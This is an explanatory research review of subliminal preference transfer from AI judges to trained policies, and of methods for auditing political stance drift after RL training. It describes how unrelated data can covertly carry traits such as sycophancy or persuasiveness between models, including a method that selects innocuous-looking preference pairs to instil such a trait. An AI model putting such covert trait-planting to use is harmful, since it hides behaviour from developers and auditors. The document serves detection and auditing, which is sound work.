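*Emission* means that the judge's preference affects its scores. In 45 of the 46 cells, judges with different favorite animals disagreed about the lists more than judges with the same favorite did. Judges scoring invented words favored letters from their own animal's name. Judges scoring numbers slightly preferred larger or smaller ones, depending on their favorite animal. The animals' order by this number preference was unrelated to their real sizes and differed between Llama and Qwen.

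Much of this came simply from having the animal's name in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "You love" with "You hate", the judges kept most of their preferences about number size. The researchers also trained policies in six cells with each of three wordings. Transfer occurred in five cells when the prompt said the judge loved the animal, in three when it said the judge hated it, and in two when it said the judge had "read about" it. So telling a judge that it hated an animal could make the policy more likely to name that animal.

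For that reason, the main experiment isn't a pure swap test. Its two judges differ both in which animal they favor and in which animal their prompts or training data mention. In a better-controlled version, one judge's prompt was "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and the other's had the animals swapped. Emission fell to a fifth or less of its former size. Across 48 pairs of runs in two cells, transfer averaged 0.018, which was borderline significant (p = 0.057). With similarly balanced fine-tuned judges, transfer averaged −0.017, slightly against the judges' preferences (p = 0.054). The evidence that a preference itself can transfer this way is therefore much weaker than the 18 positive cells suggest.

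*Absorption* depends on the policy as well as the judge. The same parameters produce the policy's lists and its answers about animals, so reinforcing a list also changes those answers a little. The researchers estimated this side effect for each list. To a first approximation, one training step then changes the preference margin by

learning rate × sum over lists of (standardized score × side effect on the margin).

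The covariance idea also applies across prompts, a case that the formula for the ideal policy can't cover. The judge's preference transfers only if the lists it scores highly also tend to be the ones that, when reinforced, make the policy more likely to name the judge's favorite animal. Suppose a judge that prefers sloths favors large numbers, but reinforcing large numbers makes this policy more likely to say "lemur". The judge will then push the policy toward lemurs.

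Something like this may have happened to Llama with number lists and the elephant and tiger judges. The correlation between scores and side effects was −0.42 before training, and the transfer was −0.039, though the evidence for a real reversal was again borderline. Across 35 cells, the correlation measured before training, averaged over several versions of each judge, moderately predicted transfer (r = 0.49). But it didn't identify the positive cells well. A classifier based on it was right 57% of the time, while guessing that no cell would be positive was right 61% of the time.

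In the *transfer* stage, these small pushes accumulate over 80 steps. As training changes the lists that the policy writes, it also changes the relation between scores and side effects. In one positive cell, this relation was indistinguishable from zero at the start and formed during training, and in some other cells it reversed. Chance could also change the result by 0.1 or more from one pair of twins to another within the same cell. That is about three times the average effect in the positive cells, so a single pair of runs gives almost no evidence about an effect this small.

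Longer training didn't always increase the transfer. In one cell trained for 160 steps at a constant learning rate, transfer peaked at about 0.10 near step 48 and had fallen to 0.02 by the end. Unlike the push from a constant reward gap, the push from text that never mentions the opinion can weaken or change direction during training.

*Behavior* is the last stage, when the shift reaches answers that a user would see. The researchers sampled answers in 12 cells. In two of them, the choice of animal appeared to move toward the judge's favorite, and the twins' shares differed by about 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points. Neither result was statistically significant after correction for the 12 tests.

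A shift in the margin can leave the answers unchanged because it affects only some forms of a name. In one of the two cells, the policy became more likely to write the capitalized singular "Warbler", the form that usually begins a direct answer, but less likely to write the plural. A sloth and lemur cell had twice as much transfer, but the probability of the capitalized singular hardly changed, and neither did the policy's choices.

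### Removing the difference between the judges' scores

To test whether the judges' different preferences caused the transfer, Kim and Choi scored each list with both judges and divided the reward into two parts. The shared part is the average of the two scores. The other part is half the difference between them, which is positive when a run's own judge scores the list higher. The researchers then trained on

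reward = shared part + α × half the difference.

With α = 1, this is the ordinary reward from the run's own judge. With α = 0, both twins get the same reward. The researchers tried this in two cells that had shown transfer, using eight pairs of runs in each:

| Cell | Transfer with α = 1 | Transfer with α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, invented words, fine-tuned judges | +0.073 | −0.034 |
| Llama, numbers, judges with system prompts | +0.089 | +0.004 |

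Both decreases were statistically significant (p = 0.023 and p = 0.031), and neither remaining value was clearly different from zero. The policies still moved about as far from their starting points and wrote about as many valid lists, so the change in reward hadn't simply stopped them from learning.

With identical rewards, the twins should on average end up the same, so the result isn't surprising, but it rules out other explanations, such as a fault in how the researchers paired or measured the runs. Doubling the difference between the judges raised transfer to 0.118 in the first cell but lowered it to 0.045 in the second, and neither change was statistically clear, so the test doesn't show that transfer grows steadily with that difference.

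The difference between the judges that mattered was a small part of the reward. In the cells with system prompts, 96–97% of the prompt's effect on the scores was the same for both judges. The remaining 3–4% can still change which lists GRPO reinforces, but an auditor who examined only the judge's average behavior would easily miss it.

Compressing the judge's scores hardly changed the transfer in either cell. The researchers replaced each group's eight scores with fixed ranks, which kept the order of the lists but discarded the size of the gaps between them. A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent the transfer either. One of the positive cells belonged to a group of cells whose final KL divergence averaged only 0.09, so the policy had changed little overall.

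### When the judge is a different model

The transfer was much weaker when the judge wasn't a copy of the policy. Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with Qwen judging Llama and Llama judging Qwen. The judges' favorite animals still affected their scores in 45 of the 46 cells, but no cell showed transfer by the researchers' criterion. The average transfer across the 46 cells, weighted toward the more precise results, was 0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.005), compared with 0.016 for judges that were copies of the policy.

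For eight of the positive cells, the researchers also trained the policies against two 8-billion-parameter judges, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. None of the 16 combinations passed the test. Average transfer fell from 0.041 to −0.007 with the larger judge from the policy's own family and to 0.012 with the larger judge from the other family. Belonging to the same model family is therefore not enough for transfer. Cloud and colleagues likewise found reliable transfer only between models with the same or a closely matched starting point.

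The four stages may explain this. A different judge's preference affects its scores for different lists. When the policy's own model and any other judge scored the same lists, the score differences caused by the animals correlated at no more than 0.12. The lists that another judge favors therefore do not particularly tend to move this policy toward that judge's animal.

This makes a judge from another family a plausible precaution, but the experiment doesn't prove that it's safe. Each combination with an 8B judge had only eight pairs of runs, and in one combination seven of the eight moved toward the judge's animal. The researchers had also picked cells that had already shown transfer, so some of the decline may be the usual drop when an unusually high result is measured again.

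Different models also share some signals. All the judges favored letters from their animals' names. In the Qwen cells with invented words, the small differences in transfer from Llama judges correlated with the alignment measured before training (r = 0.84). Ordinary prose probably contains many more such signals than lists of numbers do.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) provides direct evidence that preference data can carry hidden traits between different models. It describes a method that selects preference pairs according to how a system prompt changes a model's probabilities for the answers. The selected pairs look unrelated to the prompt, but DPO on them produces the behavior the prompt describes, even in different models. One of the prompts was an instruction to always agree with the user. Because the method picks the pairs with the strongest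 signal, the result doesn't show how often an ordinary judge would have the same effect. The paper also offers a way to detect hidden traits, called SALVE, which recovered prompts that reflected the trait from the data.

### Judges that like rude, harsh or persuasive answers

A liking for sloths is harmless, so Kim and Choi also tested traits that a developer would care about. They used system prompts to make one judge love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and its twin love being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies again wrote only numbers or invented words. Afterward, the researchers measured how the policies described their own manner. The experiment had 12 conditions, each with 40 pairs of runs.

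The table shows the transfer after 80 steps. Positive numbers mean a shift toward the judge's trait, and results in bold passed the statistical test.

| Policy and lists | Rude or polite | Harsh or gentle | Persuasive or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, invented words | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Llama, numbers | −0.01 | +0.10 | **+0.51** |
| Qwen, invented words | +0.20 | **+0.95** | **+0.42** |
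| Qwen, numbers | **−0.57** | **+0.62** | **−0.41** |

These figures are the average transfer divided by its standard deviation across pairs, so a high figure means the shift was consistent, not necessarily large. The researchers also used the probabilities the policies gave each option to work out which answers the policies would choose. Where those choices moved toward the judge's trait, they moved by at most about one percentage point.

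Six cells passed, four in the judge's direction and two against it. In one of those two, a judge that liked rude answers made Qwen's description of itself more polite than its twin's. In the other, a judge that liked persuasive answers made the description more neutral, after an early move toward the judge's trait. The rude cell is harder to interpret because Qwen's implied choices moved toward rudeness at some steps, even though the main measure ended up on the polite side. An auditor who looks only for movement toward the judge's known preferences could miss changes the judge caused in the opposite direction.

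Measurements taken before training predicted the start of these runs better than the end. The three cells with the least alignment between scores and side effects showed no transfer at any point. The other nine all moved in the predicted direction at first, but by step 80 the correlation between alignment and transfer across the 12 cells was only 0.14. Kim and Choi propose checking a judge in this way against a list of unwanted traits before training. This might identify some risky combinations of judge and policy, but it can't replace testing the finished policy.

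### Political opinions and larger models

Neither experiment tested political or moral opinions, and neither used a model as large as those companies offer to the public. Kim and Choi trained policies with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and Magistrali and colleagues trained policies with 7 billion. Cloud and colleagues found transfer, including of harmful behavior, in the much larger GPT-4.1, but they trained it to imitate a model's text and didn't use a judge's scores. According to Nature Asia, they consider favorite animals and trees simplistic traits and say that more complex ones need further research.

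An opinion about rent control may transfer differently from a favorite animal. The results of the animal experiments depended heavily on a single word in the judge's prompt, and the effect shrank when both judges' prompts used the same words. A real judge's opinion on rent control usually comes from training rather than from a prompt. Nobody has shown that such an opinion affects the judge's scores for unrelated text in a way that changes the political answers of the model trained on them.

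The form of the judge's scores also matters. In both experiments, the clearest effects came from using the judge's log-probabilities, which can reflect very small differences between two lists. Whole marks from 0 to 9 would probably hide most of these differences, while fractional scores like those Liu, Yu and colleagues used would preserve more. No one has yet compared how these scoring methods affect this kind of transfer.

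The effect may be larger in commercial training, because companies train on ordinary prose, which gives a judge's preferences more ways to affect its scores than a list of numbers does, and because some companies use an earlier version of a model to judge its successor. It may also be smaller, because commercial rewards also reflect large differences in quality, and the one longer run, of 160 steps, suggests that the effect can fade.

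For now, a developer who removes politics from the training prompts should still test the trained model on political questions. If its answers have changed slightly, a single training run can't show whether the judge caused the change. Finding out requires several runs with paired judges, a design that also works for audits in general.

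## Comparing a policy's stances before and after training

An auditor asks the policy the same contested questions before and after training, labels the stance of every answer, and compares the counts. This shows how far the policy's stances moved, but not what moved them. To attribute the change to the judge, the auditor needs a second training run with a judge that holds the opposite opinion, or a weaker substitute for that run.

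### Choosing the questions

Bhatia and colleagues built their 550 test questions, called V-PRISM, from 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. They had GPT-4o rephrase the prompts as questions, grouped the questions by meaning, chose 11 topics on which people disagree, and had GPT-4o discard purely factual questions. They then drew 50 questions at random from each topic. Each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) answered every question five times, at a sampling temperature of 0.7 and with a limit of 256 tokens, giving 2,750 answers per checkpoint.

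That range of topics suits a first audit. A developer who has already measured the judge's reward gaps should add questions on the topics with the largest gaps and on a few where the gap is close to zero. If stances also shift on the topics with almost no gap, something other than the judge's opinion on those topics is causing the shift.

Some questions should be asked in opposite wordings, as in an audit of the judge. Otherwise, a policy that tends to say yes will look hostile to immigration when it answers V-PRISM's "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

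The audit should also separate questions that training covered from questions it didn't. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models became more one-sided than the mixture. On other questions they shifted in the same direction but less, and the shift leveled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples. Testing only covered questions would therefore overstate how far an opinion had spread, but an audit limited to new questions could miss most of the shift.

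Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but they can give misleading results because they force the policy to choose. A policy that gives balanced answers 95% of the time might pick "support" every time if the options don't include a balanced answer. *GYROval* (2026) mentions a spot check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 showed no preference between the two sides. It also reviews studies of forced choice with conflicting results on the direction of the distortion. In one, the models' choices became closer to random once researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural leanings grew stronger when researchers removed the fixed options.

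Another problem with agree-or-disagree scales is that models may tend to agree with whatever statement they see, which *Framing the Narrative* (2026) calls acquiescence bias. That paper adds open-text answers for this reason and because they are closer to how people use an assistant. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also uses open answers and labels their stance automatically.

Free text should therefore be the main measure. Multiple choice is still a useful second measure because the auditor can read each option's probability directly, without sampling noise, and see small shifts that don't show up in the written answers.

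The policy should also answer as it will in use, with or without reasoning. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that their models' stances exaggerated the imbalance in the training mixture when the models answered directly, but stayed close to the mixture when they reasoned first. An auditor who switched off reasoning to save money could report a drift that users would hardly see.

The same goes for temperature. A policy that gives a one-word answer and picks "support" 60% of the time at temperature 1 will pick it about 64% of the time at 0.7 and always at 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can change the average and even make scores vary more from question to question.

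### Counting stances

When Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o label each answer's stance toward its topic, they used GPT-4o's probabilities for the three labels instead of only its top choice, and averaged them:

share of a stance = average probability of that stance over all answers and questions.

They then defined two measures for each stance:

drift magnitude = share at the end of a training stage − share at its start

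drift time = steps until the share comes close to its highest or lowest value / total steps.

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that extreme value. If support rises from 50% to 68% over 1,000 steps and comes close to its peak after 200 steps, the drift magnitude is +18 points and the drift time is 0.2.

An auditor should report all three drift magnitudes (for support, neutrality and opposition), which add up to zero. An 18-point rise in support can come from the policy giving fewer neutral answers or fewer opposing ones, and these are different changes.

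Drift time means little when a stance has barely moved, because noise then determines which checkpoint has the extreme value. In one PPO run, the change in the neutral share on abortion rounded to 0 points, yet its drift time was 0.79. Drift time also can't be more precise than the spacing of the checkpoints. Drift magnitude compares only the start and end of a stage, so it misses a stance that rises and then falls back. Plotting the share at every checkpoint is worthwhile for this reason.

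The labels also need a common direction before anyone averages them across topics. In V-PRISM, "support" on the topic of racism means support for racism, and support for the death penalty and support for abortion usually fall on opposite sides of politics. If the judge leans left, the auditor should recode each topic so that a positive change means the policy moved left.

### Choosing the grader

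The *stance grader*, the model or person that labels the answers, should not be the judge or a close relative of it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned small "student" models on each set of answers. The three teachers then compared the students' answers to new prompts. For each student, the researchers took its win rate under its own teacher, subtracted its average win rate under two teachers, and divided the difference by that average. A student that wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other averages 50%, so its excess is 20%. The preference leakage score is the average excess of the two students in a pair.

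With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score was 23.6% for students built on Mistral and 27.9% for students built on Qwen. With GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the bias doesn't appear in every pair. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers also varied how closely the grader was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation of the grader to the writer of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
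|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the grader's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These students learned by imitation, and the score fell to 5.2% when the teachers supplied only preferences between pairs of answers, which is closer to training against an AI judge. The graders were also choosing the better answer, and labeling only stance leaves less room for favoritism. But the bias was larger on subjective questions than on mathematical ones, and political questions are subjective. The risk may be modest, but using an unrelated grader takes little extra effort.

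A grader from another company can still share the judge's leanings. Christian and colleagues traced differences in what reward models value to the base models they were built on, so the grader should have a different base model from both the judge and the policy. The auditor then has to check the grader on answers whose stance is known.

*PoliticsBench* shows why a score's distance from zero can be misleading. It used Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade answers from −100 (right) to +100 (left). On average, they gave a clearly left-leaning answer +50.1, a clearly right-leaning answer −62.3, and a balanced answer +15.5. Either zero on this scale isn't neutral or the answer written to be balanced wasn't quite balanced, and with only one answer of each kind, it's impossible to tell which. Claude itself averaged +24.8 on the benchmark, which looks like a clear left lean when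 measured from zero but is only 9.3 points above the balanced answer.

A constant error of this kind cancels when the auditor subtracts the score before training from the score after it. The error doesn't cancel if training changes the style of the answers and the grader scores the new style differently.

Graders also agree less about how far an answer has shifted than about where it falls on the political spectrum. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used three graders to score 13 models' answers from left to right. The graders' scores for ordinary answers correlated at 0.91 or more, but their scores for how far answers shifted when the prompt added a user's identity and opinion correlated at only 0.38 to 0.76. An audit measures shifts, so the lower correlations are the relevant ones.

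In the same study, three people rated 100 of the answers that the graders disagreed on most. The graders' average scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.626, so the graders' scores accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings (0.626 squared). That is enough to detect a trend across many answers, but not to trust any single score.

Sorting stances into three broad categories is easier than rating them on a fine scale. Two members of Bhatia's team checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels and agreed with 92% of them, though that figure may be too high if they saw the labels first. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93.4% of 25,000 answers.

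If a grader mistakes 8% of supporting answers for opposing ones, and the same share of opposing answers for supporting ones, a true difference of 24 points will look like about 20. Random errors like these make a shift look smaller, while errors that favor one side can create a shift that isn't there. To check the grader, researchers should mix answers from before and after training, hide which are which, and have people from both sides of the issue label a few hundred. The grader's error rates should be about the same for the answers from before training as for those from after.

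### Saving checkpoints from before SFT onward

The auditor needs the base model, the starting policy that SFT produces, several checkpoints from training against the judge, and the final policy. Suppose support for rent control is 30% in the base model, 50% after SFT and 68% at the end. An auditor with only the first and last models would see a 38-point rise and might attribute all of it to the judge, although 20 points came from SFT. This is a realistic danger, since SFT set most of the stances in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues.

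Some open models allow this comparison without any new training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested OLMo 3.1 32B, OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B, whose developers published a checkpoint after each training stage. It measured how much more often a model agreed with a statement when the user had taken a position on it. The sharpest rise was in OLMo 3.1 32B, from 19 to 42 points at the DPO stage. This is a measure of sycophancy rather than absorbed opinions, but the same checkpoints could be used to study both.

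Base models continue text and don't reliably answer questions, so Bhatia and colleagues added "Response:" to the end of each question they gave these models. Part of the difference between a base model and the model after SFT may therefore come from the prompt format or from off-topic answers.

The auditor should find out who wrote the SFT examples, because the starting policy may already share the judge's preferences if the examples came from a model trained on that judge's rewards. Examples can pass on preferences without being political. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that student models picked up their teachers' preferences even when the teachers' examples contained no explicit questions of opinion.

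### Training against a mirrored judge

The best control is a swap test, with the same starting policy, prompts, settings and number of steps in both runs. One can build the mirrored judge by subtracting twice the original judge's reward gap from the score of every supporting answer:

mirrored reward = original reward − 2 × gap, for supporting answers only.

The preference for support then becomes an equally strong preference for opposition, while rewards for length, clarity and everything else stay the same. If the gap differs between topics, each topic needs its own correction. A model has to label the stance of every answer during training. A different model should grade the audit, because the policy could learn to exploit the labeling model's mistakes. Before training, the auditor should rerun the matched pairs on the mirrored judge to confirm that the gap has changed sign.

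Giving a prompted judge opposite instructions is simpler, but it can change more than the judge's opinion. In the paired animal experiments, merely naming an animal in the judge's prompt produced much of the effect. Both prompts should therefore mention both sides, in the same words where possible.

Here is an invented result for rent control. To keep the arithmetic simple, every answer either supports or opposes it. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of supporting to opposing answers.

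| Policy | Support | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0 |
| After training, judge favors support | 68% | +0.754 |
| After training, judge favors opposition | 44% | −0.241 |

The two final policies average 56% support, which is 6 points above the start. They differ by 24 points, or 12 on each side of the average:

shared change = (68 + 44)/2 − 50 = +6 points

judge-caused part = (68 − 44)/2 = 12 points each way.

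So 12 of the 18 points that the policy gained under the original judge came from the judge's opinion. The other 6 would probably have appeared under a neutral judge too, perhaps because the policy writes better arguments for rent control. Without the mirrored run, the auditor would have attributed all 18 points to the judge's opinion. With only the mirrored run, the auditor would have seen a fall of 6 points and underestimated the mirrored judge's influence by half.

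The same numbers show how strongly training pushed. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, the change in practice also depends on the model's capacity, the training procedure and how rewards vary across answers. An auditor can therefore turn the odds formula for the ideal policy around and estimate an *effective β* from what happened:

effective β = difference in final log-odds / difference in reward gaps.

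With gaps of +0.405 and −0.405, this is (0.754 + 0.241)/0.81, or about 1.2. The starting odds cancel, and so does any shift that both runs share. If the developers had set β to 25, an effective β of 1.2 would show that training had stopped far short of the ideal policy. From this estimate, if the developers halved the judge's gap and trained again in the same way, support should end at about 62%.

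Averaging over questions with very different starting levels of support makes the effective β too low, because stances near 0% or 100% have little room to move in percentage points. Suppose half the questions start at 10% support and half at 90%. With a true β of 1.2, average support would end at about 54% under one judge and 46% under the other, and the calculation would give only 0.44. A logistic regression with a separate starting level for each question avoids the problem.

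### How certain the result is

Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions one might have asked. Twenty answers to one question reveal a lot about that question but little about the others, so the sample size is the number of questions.

Suppose the figures of 68% and 44% come from 50 questions about rent control, each answered 20 times by each policy. For each question, the auditor subtracts the mirrored policy's support from the other policy's. The 50 differences average 24 points, and suppose their standard deviation is 35 points. Then

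standard error = 35/√50 = 4.9 points

95% confidence interval = 24 ± 1.96 × 4.9, or 14 to 34 points.

The part caused by the judge is half of this, so it lies between 7 and 17 points in each direction, and the effective β lies between about 0.7 and 1.8. If the auditor had treated the 1,000 answers from each policy as independent, the interval before halving would have been 20 to 28 points instead of 14 to 34, which would have greatly understated the uncertainty.

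Subtracting the two policies' scores question by question usually reduces the variance of the difference, because the same questions tend to be easy for both policies to support. In Miller's example, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores cuts the variance of their difference by a third. Sampling several answers per question also helps. In another of Miller's examples, five answers reduce the variance by 53%, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than 67%. After five, it is better to add new questions than more answers.

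If the standard deviation is 35 points, an auditor using V-PRISM's 50 questions per topic would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points. With all 550 questions together, the auditor would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points. Detecting a 5-point shift on a single topic would take nearly 400 questions.

Rewordings of one question don't count as separate questions. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, accounts for them by resampling whole groups of related answers. It can also correct for making many comparisons. Without that correction, one or two of the 33 comparisons in an audit of three stances on 11 topics would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

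All these intervals describe one pair of trained policies, so they don't show what would happen if the developers trained again with a different random seed. For that, the auditor needs several pairs of runs. Suppose the policies in three pairs differ by 18, 24 and 30 points. The average is still 24, but with only three pairs the 95% interval for the average of future pairs runs from 9 to 39 points. Adding questions would hardly narrow it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's method to more than two models on the same questions, which suits an audit with several seeds or checkpoints.

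### When a second run is too expensive

A developer who can't afford a mirrored run can compare topics within the one run. If the judge's opinions caused the drift, the policy should have moved furthest toward the judge on topics where the judge's reward gap was largest. For each topic, the auditor measures the gap before training and the change in log-odds afterward, then fits a straight line:

change in log-odds = shared change + β × reward gap.

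These invented figures follow the pattern of the rent control example:

| Topic | Reward gap | Support before | Support after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | +0.405 | 50% | 68% | +0.75 |
| Minimum wage | +0.405 | 90% | 95% | +0.75 |
| Nuclear power | 0 | 50% | 56% | +0.26 |
| Death penalty | −0.405 | 50% | 44% | −0.24 |

The line has a slope of about 1.2 and crosses zero gap at about 0.26, so a single run gives both the effective β and the shared change. Measuring the changes in percentage points would have hidden the pattern, because support for a higher minimum wage rose by only 5 points.

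Real data will be much noisier. With 11 topics, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level. Errors in measuring the gaps also flatten the fitted line. If the auditor measures each gap with 100 matched pairs, and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.3 across topics, a true slope of 1.2 will be estimated at about 0.8 on average.

A more serious problem is that a strong correlation can have other causes. If the judge and the policy share leanings from pretraining, a reward for decisive answers will bring out the policy's own leanings most on the topics where the judge's are strongest. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) shows how easily this could happen. In a close precedent for the topic test, it compared models' stances at each training stage with the stances in the training documents. Every dataset it examined,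 from pretraining to preference data, leaned the same way on each policy issue. The stances of the four pretraining datasets had an average pairwise correlation of 0.96 across issues. When all the possible sources agree this closely, a correlation with one of them is weak evidence that it, rather than another, influenced the model.

Topics also differ in how often they come up in training, how many neutral answers the policy gives at the start, and how well it argues for each side. The auditor can add these to the regression, though 11 topics are too few to support many extra terms. Chance can also create a false pattern. If support on a topic happens to be low in the first sample of answers, it will tend to be higher in the next one even without training, so the auditor should use different answers to measure the starting level and the reward gap.

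Two comparisons make the topic test more convincing. The first repeats it with the reward gaps of a judge that wasn't used in training. If those gaps predict the drift just as well, the correlation isn't evidence that the training judge caused it. The second checks whether the training judge's gaps also predict the stance changes during SFT, before that judge scored anything. If they do, and the judge played no part in making the SFT data, a shared leaning is the likelier explanation. Passing both checks is a good reason to do a mirrored run, but not a substitute for one.

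### What can make the audit misleading

When answers are labeled only as support, neutral or opposition, refusals and balanced answers both count as neutral, so a rise in refusals can look like a move toward neutrality. If a policy goes from 50% support, 10% neutral and 40% opposition to 30%, 50% and 20%, support falls by 20 points overall but rises from 56% to 60% among answers that take a side. An auditor should label refusals separately from balanced answers and report support both as a share of all answers and as a share of those that take a side. Fu and colleagues left refusals out of their stance scores and reported them separately. Excluding refusals can also mislead, for example if the policy has learned to refuse mainly when it would otherwise have opposed.

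Length causes a similar problem. If training has made the answers longer, a policy that argues both sides before reaching a conclusion may reach it past the 256-token limit. The grader then receives only the balanced part and labels the answer neutral. The auditor should grade complete answers and report how many hit the limit. *PoliticsBench* asked for answers of equal length in all its conditions. Alternatively, a separate model could summarize every answer before grading, which would also remove differences in style. When Li, Sun and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The summarizing model could change the stance, though, so someone has to check a sample of its summaries.

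Some movement doesn't show in the answers at all. A policy that refuses every question about rent control has the same counts before and after training, even if it has become much more likely to support rent control once a user gets past the refusal. To look for this, the auditor can take a matched pair of answers, one supporting and one opposing, and calculate the probability that each checkpoint gives them. The useful quantity is

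change in log(probability of supporting answer / probability of opposing answer).

In the ideal policy, this equals β times the difference in reward between the two answers, so measuring it tests the theory directly. The test needs no sampling or grader. It works best with short answers in a style the policy would use, because the probability of a long answer depends mostly on its wording.

Two policies with the same stances can also differ in how easily those stances change. Liu, Xu and colleagues compared versions of Llama that all leaned Republican after two stages of training. An attempt to override the preference without retraining flipped 2% of answers when the first stage had also leaned Republican, but 10% when it had been neutral. Repeating some questions with a little pressure from the user would show whether training has made the stances easier or harder to change. Average counts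 also don't measure how varied the answers are, so that needs separate measures.

Finally, the grader can change during an audit. Companies update and retire their models, and Li, Sun and colleagues had to switch from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0 partway through because the older model was no longer available. If one version grades the answers from before training and another grades those from after, a difference between the versions will look like drift in the policy. The auditor should save every answer and grade all the checkpoints together at the end, preferably with a downloaded model, which its developer can't withdraw. In a long project, it also helps to keep a few hundred answers with known stances and grade them again each time, since a change in their labels means the grader has drifted.

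## Measuring the loss of disagreement within and between models

Average support for a position can stay the same while disagreement disappears. Suppose a model answers 20 questions about housing, and on each one it supports intervention half the time and opposes it half the time. After training, it always supports intervention on 10 of the questions and always opposes it on the other 10. Average support is still 50%, but the model's answers to any one question no longer disagree.

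A different loss occurs when models from several companies start giving the same answers. Someone who asks a second model for another view then gets the first view again. Either loss can happen without the other, so an audit needs a measure for each.

### How a model stops voicing the minority view

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what happens when raters prefer one of two answers with probability p. In the ideal policy,

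new odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^β.

This is the earlier odds formula with the reward gap written as a percentage. If 80% of raters prefer an answer and the policy starts evenly split, β = 10 gives that answer 99.9999% of the probability. Slocum and colleagues also imagine a survey on reducing income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and three other options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the rewards reflect those shares and the policy starts with all four options equally likely, β = 10 gives the higher minimum wage more than 99.99% of the probability. Slocum and colleagues say penalty weights are typically 0.01 to 0.1, which correspond to β between 10 and 100.

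*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the near-disappearance of minority preferences *preference collapse* and stresses a different cause, the starting policy. At β = 1, the ideal policy's odds are the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds, so it reproduces the raters' shares only if the starting policy was evenly split. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answers that oppose rent control, but the starting policy supports it 90% of the time. Training lowers support to 86% at β = 1 and to 14% at β = 10. A lopsided starting policy can therefore outweigh the majority preference under weak optimization, but not when optimization is strong enough.

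In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this narrowing comes from the training objective, not from a failure of training. At common settings, the ideal policy gives nearly all its probability to very few answers, so better exploration or more computing power would only bring the model closer to that policy. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty changes the formula but doesn't remove the problem.

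The argument depends on the settings, though, and training can increase variety at first. A policy that starts at 30% support reaches an even split at about β = 2.1 and 96% support at β = 10. An auditor who tested only an early checkpoint would conclude that training had made the policy more balanced.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting policy had favored. The ideal formula would have kept the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, so real training narrowed the answers more than predicted.

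*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation for how a policy's more common stance can gain on the other even when the judge favors neither. In its simplified model of training, the push on each kind of answer is its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers support rent control, 30% oppose it and 10% are too poor to use. A neutral judge gives usable answers a reward of 1 and poor ones 0, so the average reward is 0.9 and both stances have an advantage of 0.1. The push is then 0.06 for support and 0.03 for opposition, so support gains on opposition. The push weakens as poor answers become rare.

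Training on ordinary prompts may narrow answers much less. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO against a reward model, its average reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8, but the average number of distinct kinds of answer fell only from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 and the variety of wording increased, but none of these measures counted stances.

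### Remedies and their costs

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for *entropy*, which is the average of −log(probability) over the policy's own answers. It is higher when the policy spreads its probability more widely. The objective becomes

average reward + entropy,

and they prove that the ideal policy then gives each answer a share of exp(reward) / sum of exp(reward). If every supporting answer has an opposing counterpart, a policy trained on the 60% judge ends at 60% support wherever it started. They call this *preference matching*.

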